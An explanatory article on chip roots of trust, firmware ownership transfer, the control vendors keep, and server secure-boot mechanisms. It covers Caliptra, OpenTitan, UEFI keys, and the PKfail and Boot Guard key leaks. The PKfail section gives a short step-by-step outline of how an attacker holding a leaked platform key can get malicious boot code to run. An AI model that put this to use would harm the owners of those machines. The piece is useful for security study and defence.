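# Transferring ownership of a chip's root of trust, and the control its vendor keeps

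## What a root of trust does and what it means to own one

A root of trust is the part of a chip that checks the first firmware to run and holds the secrets that establish the chip's identity. The US standards institute NIST describes firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power is off. In a server, the processors, storage systems, network controllers and even cooling units run their own firmware. Anyone who can change that firmware can usually change what the hardware does without the operating system detecting it.

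The company that made a chip or server usually decides which firmware it will accept. Some newer designs let a buyer install its own keys and later hand the chip on to another owner. Two open-source designs are central here. OpenTitan is a security chip, and Caliptra is a root of trust that sits inside larger server chips and was developed with contributions from engineers at AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It is harder to tell whether the original maker has given up control of the chip after such a handover, because the maker also supplied the code that checks the firmware and ran the factory where the chip got its first secrets.

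### From power-on to running firmware

In a server processor with Caliptra inside, Caliptra fills about a quarter of a square millimetre, and its small core is among the first parts of the chip to start when power arrives. The core first runs the boot ROM, which is code the manufacturer fixes in the silicon so that nobody can rewrite it afterwards. Every later check depends on this code, which would be no use for catching rewritten firmware if an attacker could rewrite it too.

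The boot ROM uses a public-key signature to check whether the firmware it receives is genuine. The signer keeps a private key, which is a long secret number, and gives out a matching public key. To sign a piece of firmware, the signer computes its hash (a short fingerprint that changes substantially if a single bit of the firmware changes) and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it, so the chip needs the right public key but no secret.

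The chip's fuses hold a hash that determines which key is the right one, and the key itself comes with the firmware. A fuse is a bit of on-chip memory that can be written once and never reset. Storing whole keys in fuses would be wasteful, because one of the quantum-resistant public keys that Caliptra accepts is 2,592 bytes long, while a hash takes 48 bytes whatever the size of the key.

The Open Compute Project, a consortium in which data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs, describes the basic procedure in its *Hardware Secure Boot* specification. The ROM first copies the public key and the first piece of firmware into memory inside the chip, so that nobody can swap the firmware after it is checked but before it runs. The ROM then hashes the key and compares the result with the value stored in the fuses. If the two match, it uses the key to verify the signature on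 the firmware.

Caliptra's ROM does rather more. In version 2.0 of the Caliptra specification, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) publishes, the main steps are these:

1. The ROM hashes the vendor's list of keys in the firmware package and compares the result with a hash that the vendor burned into fuses at the factory. A mismatch stops the boot.
2. It does the same for the owner's keys, if the owner has burned a hash into a separate set of fuses.
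3. It checks that nobody has revoked the vendor key in use. Revocation also works by burning fuses, so a vendor whose key leaks can retire it and move to the next on the list.
4. It verifies the vendor's signature and then the owner's. Both cover a table of contents with a hash for each piece of firmware.
5. It hashes each piece and compares the result with the table.
6. It compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in fuses and rejects anything older, even with valid signatures. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an old release with a known hole.

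Dual signing requires firmware to carry both the vendor's and the owner's signatures. The vendor's key hash is burned into fuses at the factory, but the owner's is added later, in the field, if at all. When the owner's fuses are blank, Caliptra takes the owner key from the firmware package, holds it until the next cold boot and reports it to outside parties. The fuses then don't prevent someone else from supplying a different owner key after the next cold boot.

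Once the firmware passes, it loads the next piece and checks its signature before running it, and each later stage does the same. This start-up sequence is called secure boot. A failed check doesn't necessarily make the machine unusable, since the Open Compute Project expects devices to fall back on a recovery procedure that also enforces signatures. A valid signature is evidence of who approved the firmware but not of what the firmware does, which is why it matters whose key the fuses point to.

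### Proving to outsiders what is running

A customer renting a machine remotely cannot watch it perform secure boot, but can check what it booted through attestation, a signed statement by the device of which hardware it is and which firmware it runs. At each stage of the boot, the device records a hash of the code it is about to run, and these hashes, called measurements, go into the statement. An outside verifier, not the device, judges the measurements, usually after the code has already run.

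Caliptra signs such statements with keys derived from a random secret unique to each chip. At the factory, a certificate authority (a signing service) run by the vendor issues a certificate for the chip's first identity key, and that key is used to certify further keys, down to the one that signs the statement. The verifier sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so that nobody can replay an old answer, and then follows the certificates up to one it already accepts. The Open Compute Project calls the body that issues device identity certificates the "PKI owner" (for public-key infrastructure). The PKI owner is normally the vendor on a new chip, and need not be the party that controls the firmware.

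One worked case in the Caliptra specification gives an idea of how much a verifier can learn. Suppose a machine starts on firmware version A, updates to version B without rebooting, and then updates to C. Version B turns out to have a serious flaw. A statement that covered only the firmware at boot and the firmware now would show A and C, and the flawed version would escape notice. Caliptra therefore keeps a running register and folds each new measurement into it:

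new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Version B could have tampered with measurements in ordinary memory while it ran, but it could not have reversed the hash. A verifier who replays the log of updates against the register will therefore find B in the log. The verifier can also see the owner key, because Caliptra includes it in its certificates. These checks can be trusted only as far as the secret and the certificate at the top of the chain, both of which come from the factory.

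### Owning a chip and buying one

In *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (2018), IBM researchers Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne define a device's owner as the party that controls which firmware may run on it. This definition of ownership fits the mechanism best. The owner doesn't have to buy the device, keep it on its premises or hold the intellectual property in the firmware. A party becomes the owner by installing a key, or a certificate for one, that the device uses to verify firmware. The owner then usually uses its key to sign other parties' keys, so that it can delegate routine signing and still decide who may do it.

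By this test, the first owner is usually the manufacturer, which installs its own key and firmware before the sale. Palmer and colleagues observed that in servers with secure boot, the firmware owner is typically the system's maker, and that the configuration it ships determines whether anyone else can take over. A company can therefore buy servers and install them in its own racks without owning them in this sense.

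OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* document adds a second right to the first. Its owner may sign code for the chip to run and may also sign the commands that change who the owner is. The two can come apart, since a party might be free to choose firmware and still have no say over who replaces it. (How a device records its owner and moves to the next one is a subject of its own.)

Several parties have a stake in a device. Hillier and Zhang, Nvidia engineers who wrote the Open Compute Project's specification for transferring device ownership, distinguish the vendor, which makes the chip, from the platform vendor, which builds chips into a complete system and may itself count as an owner. The buyer is often a cloud company, and the tenant rents the machine and has its data pass through it. Hillier and Zhang sketch an arrangement in which a tenant holds the key used to approve firmware while the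 cloud company keeps the key used to take the machine back. Their term "device owner" means a purchaser who now wants to take ownership. Palmer and colleagues' usage is clearer, because a purchaser that has installed no key has no technical control over the firmware.

This gap has become a political matter for firms and states that buy foreign AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator pointed to a US proposal for tracking functions in exported chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025). Nvidia replied in a blog post, quoted in heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, that its chips should have no back doors, kill switches or spyware.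 A House committee passed a text of the US proposal in March 2026 that would require exported chips to have a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Congress is now considering the bill for the annual defence act, and a congressman says Nvidia told him it could implement the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A buyer cannot remove such a function if it is in firmware that only the vendor can sign, even when the chips are in the buyer's own building and under its own courts. Stanford researchers similarly found that "sovereign AI" deals generally give countries control over location and jurisdiction but not over the underlying technology, as Chang (2026) reports in *Sovereign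 AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*.

### Four powers a vendor may keep

Any power over a device that the vendor keeps after the buyer has installed owner keys is residual control. Four such powers matter most:

- getting its own code to run on the chip
- impersonating the chip in attestation
- removing the owner's keys or locking the owner out
- reading secrets through debug access

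How much a buyer should worry about each kind of control the vendor keeps depends on where the vendor has to be to use it. CHIPS Alliance and Hillier and Zhang both separate attackers with physical access from remote ones in their threat models, and the same distinction is useful for vendors. In a middle case, the vendor can act only if the owner helps, for instance by installing an update. A foreign vendor that would have to collect ten thousand chips and connect to them one by one is a much smaller threat than one that can act from its own office.

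Running code is probably the most serious of the four, since firmware with enough privilege can do much of the rest. If the boot ROM accepts the vendor's signature alone, the vendor can sign any firmware it likes without access to the device. It still has to get the firmware onto the machine, which ordinarily requires the owner's staff or an update channel they have left open. Dual signing makes this considerably harder. The Open Compute Project requires that neither signature override the other, so the vendor's new firmware will not boot until the owner has signed it too. This does little to protect an owner that signs every release without reading it. The owner also cannot run its own fix for a flaw until the vendor signs it.

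Someone can impersonate a chip without any contact with it. Anyone who kept a copy of the chip's factory secret could derive its identity keys and answer a verifier from another machine. The Caliptra specification treats theft of that secret before delivery as a threat that the design should address. A vendor could impersonate a chip more directly, because it runs the certificate authority and could certify a key that belongs to no genuine chip. Impersonation would harm those who rely on attestation, such as a tenant who sends confidential data to what looks like a locked-down accelerator.

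The Open Compute Project's documents are hard to reconcile on whether a vendor may remove an owner. *Hardware Secure Boot* forbids manufacturers from keeping master unlock keys, backdoor keys or recovery keys, and says customer keys should replace the manufacturer's or, under dual signing, be primary. Hillier and Zhang, however, provide for a vendor override, a command signed by the vendor that removes the current owner's keys without the owner's authorization. They intend it for returns and repairs, especially when an owner has lost the key needed to unlock the device. Vendors can choose whether to let owners disable it. The override can also protect buyers. If a thief intercepts a shipment and installs keys first, the chips will not boot the buyer's firmware, but the vendor can make them usable by wiping those keys.

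Caliptra's override also appears to require some access to the machine. CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* describes it as a challenge and response over I3C, a bus on the circuit board, while the chip is in a recovery mode that it enters when its ownership record is missing or corrupt. A vendor would need either physical possession of the board or control of a device already on that bus. That device is most likely the baseboard management controller, the small computer administrators use to run a server remotely, so "physical access" may in practice mean access to the owner's management network.

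Engineers tracing a fault use a test port, commonly JTAG, to halt a processor and read its contents. On a machine in service, the same port can expose everything. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of debug features that show an operator any tenant's raw, unencrypted registers. Using the port normally requires having the chip on a bench, although Caliptra also accepts some debug requests through its ordinary interface to the rest of the processor. Caliptra clears its own secrets before the port opens. It also records the debug state in the certificates it issues, so a verifier that reads them can refuse to send work to an unlocked chip.

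## How a device records its owner and accepts the next one

A new device holds no keys, so it cannot check whether the person installing the first one is entitled to. The security of that first installation has to rely on where the device is and who can reach it, whereas later handovers can rely on a signature from the current owner. Palmer and colleagues describe three common approaches: the first user installs keys in the field, the manufacturer installs a temporary key for shipping, or the manufacturer installs permanent keys at the factory.

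### Installing the first key

Installing the first keys in the field is called imprinting. Stajano and Anderson, in *The Resurrecting Duckling* (1999), took the word from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who observed that a newly hatched duckling treats the first moving, noisy object it sees as its mother. Similarly, a device built on this principle obeys the first party that sends it a secret key. It stays bound to that owner until it "dies", when it erases the key and becomes ready for another owner. Stajano and Anderson, who had household gadgets and hospital thermometers in mind, recommended sending the key through an electrical contact, because touching the device leaves no doubt about which one is receiving it.

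Imprinting is vulnerable because a thief who reaches the device first becomes its owner. The buyer's organisation normally certifies the keys of each new device that joins its network, but Palmer and colleagues point out that it may be unable to tell a legitimate device from a software imitation or from real hardware containing an attacker's key. Stolen hardware is especially hard to detect, since it passes any test of being genuine and can report legitimate firmware while running the attacker's. Some designs allow a second imprinting after the device wipes its secrets. Others blow a fuse to prevent one, which also makes a thief's imprint permanent.

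A temporary transport key is a secret that the manufacturer loads into every device in a large batch and shares with the next organisation that will handle them. This suits cheap devices, because checking a shared secret takes little computing power. But one leak exposes the whole batch, so both organisations have to guard the key. The manufacturer also has to know which organisation comes next, but it often makes devices before anyone has ordered them.

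For permanent keys, the device generates its own key pair inside a secure factory, and the manufacturer signs a certificate that ties the public key to that device. Manufacturers set up Trusted Platform Modules, the security chips in many PCs, this way. IBM does the same for one of its cryptographic cards, but only after sealing the electronics in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. Palmer and colleagues prefer this method where security matters most, because the device can prove its identity and protect itself before it leaves the factory.

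The factory is then the weak point. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard Specification* (2026), an industry standard for bringing new devices under management, gives an example of the factory step. It classes this step as trust on first use, meaning that an unowned device accepts the first owner key it receives. The procedure relies on a safe environment. If the device has no write-once memory, someone may be able to replace its credentials later.

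Manufacturers can also combine these methods. In one of Palmer and colleagues' examples, the vendor controls one portion of the firmware with permanent keys and the customer imprints secondary keys for the rest, so the customer becomes the owner of only part of the device.

### One record and one signed command

Devices change owners more often than sales records suggest. On an open test floor, anyone may replace the keys. Before shipping, the manufacturer installs production keys to check that signature verification works, and the customer may then replace those with its own. Palmer and colleagues propose handling all these changes with one small record and one kind of command. The record takes less than 6 kilobytes, even with full certificates, and holds four values:

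- the current owner, whose key the device uses to check commands
- the previous owner
- the designated successor, if there is one, in which case the device rejects a transfer to anybody else
- a reversibility setting, which determines whether the previous owner may take the device back

To transfer the device, the current owner signs a command with its private key, which never enters the device. The device verifies the signature and then updates the record. Osborne, Palmer and Visegrady (2018), in *Managing transfer of device ownership*, IBM's patent on the scheme, set out the update. If the record holds previous owner P, current owner C, successor S and reversibility R, and the command contains new values N, S′ and R′, the change is:

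(P, C, S, R) → (C, N, S′, R′)

When ownership changes, the device records the outgoing owner as the previous owner, replacing the earlier entry. It therefore stores only one past owner. Anyone who wants a longer history can collect the signed transfers and check them without the device.

### A handover between two Utopias

Palmer and colleagues illustrate the scheme with two mutually suspicious states. The Republic of Utopia wants to hand a device to the People's Republic of Utopia. The simplest handover runs as follows:

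1. Utopia is the current owner, and the record shows no previous one.
2. Utopia moves the device from its first key to a second key of its own, as an organisation might do routinely. The first key becomes the previous owner.
3. Utopia signs a command that makes the People's Republic the current owner, with reversibility off. Utopia's second key is now the previous owner, but it no longer carries any power over the device.
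4. The People's Republic accepts by moving the device to another key of its own. This pushes Utopia's key out of the record.
5. The People's Republic erases the previous-owner entry, and the device is a clean slate again.

Utopia could instead turn reversibility on at step 3. Both states would then control the device for a time, because the People's Republic would be the current owner but Utopia could cancel the handover. This is a sensible precaution if Utopia is worried that it typed in the wrong key. The People's Republic would be unwise to put any secrets on the device until Utopia's right to cancel has ended.

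A third possibility is to pass the device through a service key that both states hold. Utopia can then release the device before the People's Republic is ready to receive it, or even before anyone has chosen a recipient. A manufacturer might similarly use a service key to mark stock as ready for a later customer. The table shows who can take the device at each stage.

| Current owner | Terms of the handover | Can Utopia take it back? | Can the People's Republic take it? |
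|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia | Not yet begun | Already has it | No |
| People's Republic | Utopia may cancel | Yes | Already has it |
| People's Republic | Final | No | Already has it |
| Service key | Utopia may cancel | Yes, with its own key or the service key | Yes, with the service key |
| Service key | Final, with no named successor | Yes, with the service key | Yes, with the service key |
| Service key | Final, with the People's Republic as named successor | No | Yes, with the service key |

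In the fifth row, Utopia can still take the device back, even though reversibility is off and the transfer looks permanent. The device treats anyone with the service key as the current owner, and Utopia still has a copy, so it can sign an ordinary transfer to itself. Palmer and colleagues acknowledge that the bar on taking the device back is only a policy restriction in this case.

Naming the People's Republic as successor fixes this, since the device will then refuse a transfer to anyone else. The two sides can prepare the final transfer certificate offline. But under the patent, a signed request may name a new successor, so the device would have to stop a holder of the service key from naming someone else. Until the People's Republic completes the transfer, either state could also presumably use the service key to approve firmware, so the People's Republic should probably install fresh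 firmware once it has sole control.

### What a quorum can and cannot do

The two states could own the device jointly instead of transferring it. Palmer and colleagues note that their record extends easily to this case. The device would store how many signatures a critical command needs and ignore any such command with fewer.

If a chip has n owners and a command needs signatures from k of them, any k owners can act together, and any n − k + 1 can block a change by refusing to sign. Suppose five states share a chip with a threshold of four signatures. Any four can then make a change that the fifth opposes, and any two can block one. Raising the threshold to five gives every state a veto, but it also lets any one of them delay an urgent security fix, and if one loses its key, the others can no longer change anything.

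Some proposals for AI chips rely on this kind of arrangement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, that could enforce rules on how the chip is used. The chip's owner alone or a quorum of states could set those rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a chip that refuses to train a model above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. The chip would accept new firmware or rules only if all, or a large fraction, of the participating states signed them.

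Such an agreement appeals to a state because it gives that state a lasting say over how others use the technology. Without that say, a country with a strong army that is falling behind in AI might feel pressure to use its military advantage while it still has one. States that can make their own chips could still leave the agreement by building ordinary chips, but this would take time, and the others could react.

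A quorum can block changes much more easily than it can make them happen. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that whoever operates the chips could decline to install even a fully signed update. That is acceptable if the chip only needs to report truthfully which rules it is following, but not if everyone must follow the new ones. Proving that a party has not signed something is also hard, since it would probably require evidence from every device that holds the party's private key. If approval does not have to be unanimous, a state in the minority could not easily rule out that the others had secretly approved a second set of rules.

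Joint owners also depend on the code that counts the signatures. If the vendor wrote that code and it accepts another key as well, the quorum does not protect them from the vendor.

A simpler version keeps the quorum outside the chip. OpenTitan suggests that an owner might store its most valuable key in an offline signing machine that several people must unlock together. This protects well against one careless or dishonest employee. It is less useful between rival states, because the chip receives a single ordinary signature and cannot check how many people approved it, so the states would all have to trust whoever runs the signing machine.

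### Authorised transfer and trust on first use

The IBM scheme has a practical drawback, which is that the device must be running to process each transfer. New hardware usually passes from manufacturer to distributor to buyer in a sealed box. The FIDO standard, whose editors and contributors include engineers at Intel, Dell and Qualcomm, deals with this by recording the transfers in a separate file called an ownership voucher. Version 2.0, from April 2026, works roughly like this:

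1. At the factory, the device stores a hash of the manufacturer's public key. It also generates a secret and uses it to compute a check code for the voucher's header. Only a holder of the secret can compute the code, so a mismatch later will reveal that someone has reprogrammed the device.
2. The manufacturer signs the distributor's public key, the distributor signs the retailer's, and the retailer signs the buyer's. Each signature goes into the voucher while the device stays in its box.
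3. When the buyer first switches the device on, it typically asks a directory server for the address of its prospective owner and connects.
4. The device proves its identity. The buyer's server signs a fresh random number and sends the voucher.
5. The device compares the manufacturer's key with the stored hash, verifies the check code and follows the signatures to the last key. This must be the key that the buyer has just used.
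6. The buyer's server installs new credentials, including a hash of a new key of the buyer's in place of the manufacturer's.

The next voucher starts from the buyer's key, so the buyer can resell the device without asking the manufacturer to sign anything. But the device's identity key stays the same across transfers. Some devices allow only a limited number of transfers, for instance because each one uses up write-once memory.

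Trust on first use requires no voucher. The two methods differ most clearly when a thief intercepts a shipment. A device that requires a voucher will reject the thief, because no signature in the chain leads to the thief's key. Under trust on first use, the device accepts the thief as its owner. The buyer can detect this through attestation, but then needs some way to remove the thief as owner.

Vouchers don't completely remove the race to be first. A dishonest distributor could sign the same device over to two buyers, and the device's checks wouldn't detect it. Whichever buyer onboarded the device first would replace its credentials and shut the other out. The manufacturer could also sign a device over twice, but only until the first onboarding. Still, a race among a few known companies is a much smaller risk than one open to anyone who can get access to the device.

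The main objection to vouchers is the administration they require. Each device needs its own, and a supplier may lose one or sign it over to the wrong key. A buyer can use its key to return a device by signing the voucher back to an earlier party in the chain, but if it has lost the key, the device needs a factory-style reset, which not all hardware allows. Hillier and Zhang chose trust on first use for the Open Compute Project because they considered authorised transfers too burdensome for large cloud companies. OpenTitan offers a lighter form of authorisation, in which the current owner names the next owner's key before handing over the chip.

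Trust on first use tends to leave more power with the vendor, because a buyer may need the vendor override to remove a thief as the device's owner. Stajano and Anderson proposed an early form of this override, "escrowed seppuku", for owners who had lost their key. Someone such as the manufacturer would hold a master password that makes the device erase its record of its owner. FIDO's standard similarly gives owners the option of leaving the original credentials in place so that a trusted supplier can recover the device later. The FIDO Alliance warns that this can be a security problem when the parties belong to different organisations, because earlier participants know those credentials.

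Even a flawless voucher doesn't transfer everything that Palmer and colleagues mean by ownership. FIDO defines the owner as the last party in the chain, with a right to run the onboarding protocol and perhaps to operate the device. Onboarding connects the device to the buyer's management service, and can deliver passwords, settings and programs to the software that the service controls. It doesn't by itself change which keys the root of trust uses to check firmware. A buyer with a valid voucher could therefore manage a server while only the vendor could sign its firmware. Onboarding could also deliver an owner key for the root of trust, but the key could be installed only if the chip's designers had provided a way to do so.

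## Owner keys on the server processors in use today

Most server designs give buyers some way to install their own keys, but buyers can usually use those keys only to control which operating system may start. Before the operating system starts, the machine runs board firmware, which sets up the memory, storage and network hardware. The system maker, such as Dell or Lenovo, normally supplies and signs this firmware. Code from the processor vendor, such as Intel or AMD, runs even earlier. A buyer's control therefore depends on how early in the boot the machine first uses the buyer's key.

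| Mechanism | What it checks | Where the key or its hash is stored | Who can change it | What runs before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEFI Secure Boot | Operating system loaders and add-in card firmware | Rewritable memory on the board | The holder of the platform key, or usually someone at the machine | Early board firmware |
| Intel Boot Guard | The first block of board firmware | Fuses in the chipset | Nobody, once the system maker has set it | Intel's microcode and a module signed by Intel |
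| AMD Platform Secure Boot | Board firmware | Fuses in the processor | Nobody, once the system maker has set it | AMD's security processor |
| OpenPOWER secure boot | Board firmware | Rewritable memory on the processor module | In principle, the owner | The processor's own start-up engine |

### Enrolling keys in UEFI Secure Boot

UEFI is the standard interface between board firmware and operating systems. Its Secure Boot feature uses four stores of keys and hashes, which NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), written for administrators by the US National Security Agency, sets out:

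- The allow list, called db, holds certificates and hashes for programs that may run during boot.
- The deny list, called dbx, holds certificates and hashes for programs that may not run, and it overrides the allow list.
- The key exchange keys authorise changes to both lists.
- The platform key authorises changes to the key exchange keys, and can also authorise changes to the lists. Each machine has only one.

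The platform key is the master key, although the firmware never uses it to check boot programs. A new server normally arrives with the system maker's platform key, key exchange keys from the maker and Microsoft, and several Microsoft certificates in the allow list. The maker may use the same platform key for every machine it sells.

A buyer can replace all of this. Microsoft tells makers to block unsigned changes to the stores, except by someone who is physically present and using the firmware menus. That person can typically clear the platform key, which puts the machine into setup mode. AWS's *How UEFI Secure Boot works with Amazon EC2 instances* explains that a machine in this mode accepts unsigned changes to every store. The buyer writes its own lists and key exchange keys, and then its own platform key, which ends setup mode. This is a form of trust on first use. The menus can also restore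 the factory certificates, so a buyer that relies on its own keys has to restrict access to the menus.

Holding the platform key is most useful to a buyer that wants to trust fewer programs than Microsoft does. Microsoft uses one of its certificates to approve other companies' boot software, including shim, the small program that most Linux distributions use to start under Secure Boot. A machine that accepts this certificate also accepts any flawed software that Microsoft signs with it by mistake. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), researchers at the firmware security company Binarly, describe one such module in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*. It had a memory flaw that an attacker could use to bypass Secure Boot on any machine that trusted the certificate.

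The usual remedy is to add the flawed program to the deny list, but the list has limited space. NSA notes that after the BlackLotus malware exploited a flaw in the Windows loader, the hashes that needed blocking would not fit in the deny list on many machines. A buyer whose allow list contains only its own certificate avoids much of this problem because it never allowed those loaders.

Removing other companies' certificates can also disable hardware. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2020) found that firmware on add-in cards failed to load on a machine with custom keys and no manufacturer keys. The machine may still boot, but without the storage controller or network card that the firmware starts. The buyer can add a hash of each card's firmware to the allow list, but would have to add a new hash whenever it updated that firmware.

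Even the strictest lists don't give the buyer control of the board firmware, which contains the code that reads them. Anyone who can sign a new version of the firmware can write one that ignores the lists. Secure Boot also doesn't start checking until the second of the six boot phases NSA describes, and in a fast-boot mode the firmware may skip checking programs that it uses often or that haven't changed. By Palmer and colleagues' definition, the buyer owns the operating system loader, while the system maker still owns the firmware beneath it.

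### Who maintained the keys when Microsoft's certificates expired

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates, issued in 2011, expired in 2026. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, all Windows-based devices had carried the same set since Windows first supported Secure Boot. The certificate for Microsoft's key exchange key expired on June 24, the one for other companies' boot software on June 27, and the one for the Windows loader on October 19.

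Machines without the replacement certificates still start normally, according to a November 2026 update to *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026* (2025). Secure Boot ignores a certificate's expiry date. In *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a white paper for the UEFI Forum, Yao and Brogan (2026) propose stating this rule more clearly in the standard. However, Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) warns that these machines can no longer receive new versions of the Windows boot manager, additions to the deny list, or fixes for newly discovered flaws in the early boot process.

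To keep updating the lists, Microsoft needs its new key exchange key on each machine, and only the holder of the platform key can authorise that. Microsoft doesn't hold the platform keys on ordinary hardware. Lenovo, Dell, HP and Supermicro own theirs, as the firmware security company Eclypsium points out, so each maker has to sign Microsoft's new key before Windows can install it. If Windows finds no signed copy for a machine, it logs an error with instructions for the administrator to check with the manufacturer, according to Microsoft's *Windows Server Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026* (RoySasabe, 2026).

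The expiry was therefore a good test of who maintains the keys. Windows PCs mostly receive the new certificates automatically, but administrators have to install them by hand on servers, except on recent models that came with them. Some machines need a firmware update first, and the maker may have stopped producing updates for that model. In July 2026, *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026) reported that some older devices without maker updates might be unable to take the new certificate. Virtual machines can have the same trouble, with the virtualisation company in the maker's role. One administrator replying to RoySasabe quoted a notice in which Broadcom said it had no automated way to update the platform key on affected machines.

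A buyer that had installed its own platform key could have signed Microsoft's new key without waiting for the maker, but it would have had to do this work across its whole fleet. Under the strictest practice NSA describes, with a different platform key in every machine, it would have needed a separate signature for each machine. According to NSA, most owners find Microsoft's decisions about what to trust sufficient.

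Yao and Brogan's paper proposes to remove the dependence on the maker by letting the holder of any existing key exchange key add another. Deleting one would still require the platform key. The change would help owners of old machines, but it would slightly weaken the control of a buyer that holds its own platform key and has kept Microsoft's key exchange key, because Microsoft could add more key exchange keys without the buyer's approval. This would give Microsoft only a little more power, since it can already change the lists on such a machine, but a buyer that later wanted to shut Microsoft out would have to look for added keys. The UEFI Forum had not approved the proposal when it published the paper in April 2026.

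### Test keys in finished products

The expiry caused trouble where makers had stopped maintaining their platform keys. Other makers had never created their own. American Megatrends International (AMI), whose firmware many system makers adapt for their products, included test platform keys in its code and expected its customers to replace them. Many makers shipped the test keys anyway, even though the certificates were named "DO NOT TRUST".

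Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports a scan of tens of thousands of firmware images that major makers had released over a decade. More than 10% contained an untrusted platform key. The scan found 22 different untrusted keys and almost 850 affected devices. The affected images dated from May 2012 to June 2024. Some of the keys were in both gaming laptops and server boards.

Binarly also found the private half of one key. Someone, apparently an employee of a company that develops firmware for other makers, had published it on GitHub in an encrypted file with a four-character password. Binarly linked that key to 364 products. An attacker who has the private key and administrator access to one of these machines doesn't need to find a software flaw:

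1. The attacker creates a new key exchange key and signs it with the leaked platform key, so the machine accepts it.
2. The attacker uses the new key to add a malicious program's hash to the allow list.
3. The attacker copies the program to the boot disk and restarts the machine, which runs the program before the operating system.

Binarly had no evidence that the other keys had leaked. They were still unsafe, because AMI had shared them with its commercial partners, any of which might have lost or used them. The buyer did not choose who held the machine's master key, and usually had no reason to suspect that the maker had not chosen either.

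Binarly then invited the public to upload firmware for checking. Pagani (2024) reports in *PKfail Two Months Later* that by September 2024 people had submitted 10,095 different images, and 791 of them, just under 8%, contained an untrusted key. (Pagani gives the rate as 8.5%, which is the ratio of affected images to safe ones.) The affected machines included enterprise servers, cash machines, medical devices and voting machines. People worried about their hardware may have been more likely to upload its firmware, so this sample can't establish how common the problem was. The rate is consistent, though, with the 8% Binarly had earlier found in firmware released in the previous four years.

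PKfail could be repaired because the platform key is stored in rewritable memory. Binarly's *BRLY-2024-005* (2024) advises replacing the key and then checking the other three stores, since an attacker may already have changed them. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, directs users to manufacturers' firmware updates and to a key-replacement tool from Microsoft and its partners. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among that year's new releases.

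### Intel Boot Guard and the MSI leak

Intel Boot Guard checks the board firmware itself, with a key hash that nobody can replace. The boot runs as follows:

1. The processor's microcode authenticates a small module that Intel has written and signed, as Intel describes, and loads it into memory inside the processor.
2. Intel's module reads the key manifest, a signed file that the system maker supplies. It checks the maker's root key against a hash in the chipset's fuses.
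3. The key manifest contains the hash of a second key, which the module uses to check a second file, the boot policy manifest.
4. That file contains a hash of the first block of board firmware. The module hashes the block and compares the two.
5. The first block then checks the rest of the firmware, which later enforces UEFI Secure Boot.

The second key lets the holder of the root key delegate by authorising several signing keys for different products, without programming the fuses again.

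A buyer could in principle hold the root key. Żygowski's instructions for coreboot, an open-source replacement for board firmware, have the user generate both keys. This works only on a board with blank fuses, and system makers that use Boot Guard burn their own hash into them. *Intel® Boot Guard*, a guide for firmware developers, says there must be no way to disable the feature once it is enabled. A cloud company that orders boards to its own design could presumably have its own hash burned in, but Intel's signed module and microcode would still run first.

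Permanence is useful while the maker keeps its private key secret. In April 2023 the ransomware group Money Message broke into MSI, a maker of PCs and circuit boards. The group demanded $4 million, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, and began publishing the stolen files after saying MSI had decided not to pay. The files included four private keys for Boot Guard and 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affected 57 MSI products. Matrosov and Pagani say 116 devices depended on the Boot Guard keys, as did Help Net Security at the time. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) gives 166 products and doesn't explain the difference.

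Anyone with these Boot Guard keys can sign altered firmware that the affected boards will accept as genuine. An attacker still has to get the firmware onto a board, so the leak alone did not compromise any machine. Binarly examined the firmware on MSI's website and found no sign that the intruders had planted malicious code. But MSI cannot replace the leaked key with an update, because the boards' fuses will continue to specify it. Binarly warns that revoking such a key may take years or be impossible by design.

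The MSI leak was one of several. In 2022 someone published five Boot Guard private keys, and Matrosov and Pagani counted 47 affected products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In 2025 two more keys were found in a firmware update package for computers made by Clevo, and Binarly found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that used the leaked keys. A customer who had carefully checked Gigabyte's security would have had little reason to ask about Clevo's. It can also be hard to tell which products a leak affects. Binarly named Supermicro among the companies affected by the 2023 MSI leak, but Supermicro told PC Gamer (*Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*) that its review so far had found its products unaffected.

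The leaks also let owners of these boards sign their own firmware, which the makers had prevented. Anyone else who downloaded the keys can sign firmware for the boards too, so this ability is of little use for security.

### AMD processors locked to one maker's boards

AMD's Platform Secure Boot also ties board firmware to a key hash in fuses, but these fuses are in the processor. Once a system maker has burned in its hash, the processor will run only firmware signed with that maker's key. This restriction still applies if someone moves the processor to another board.

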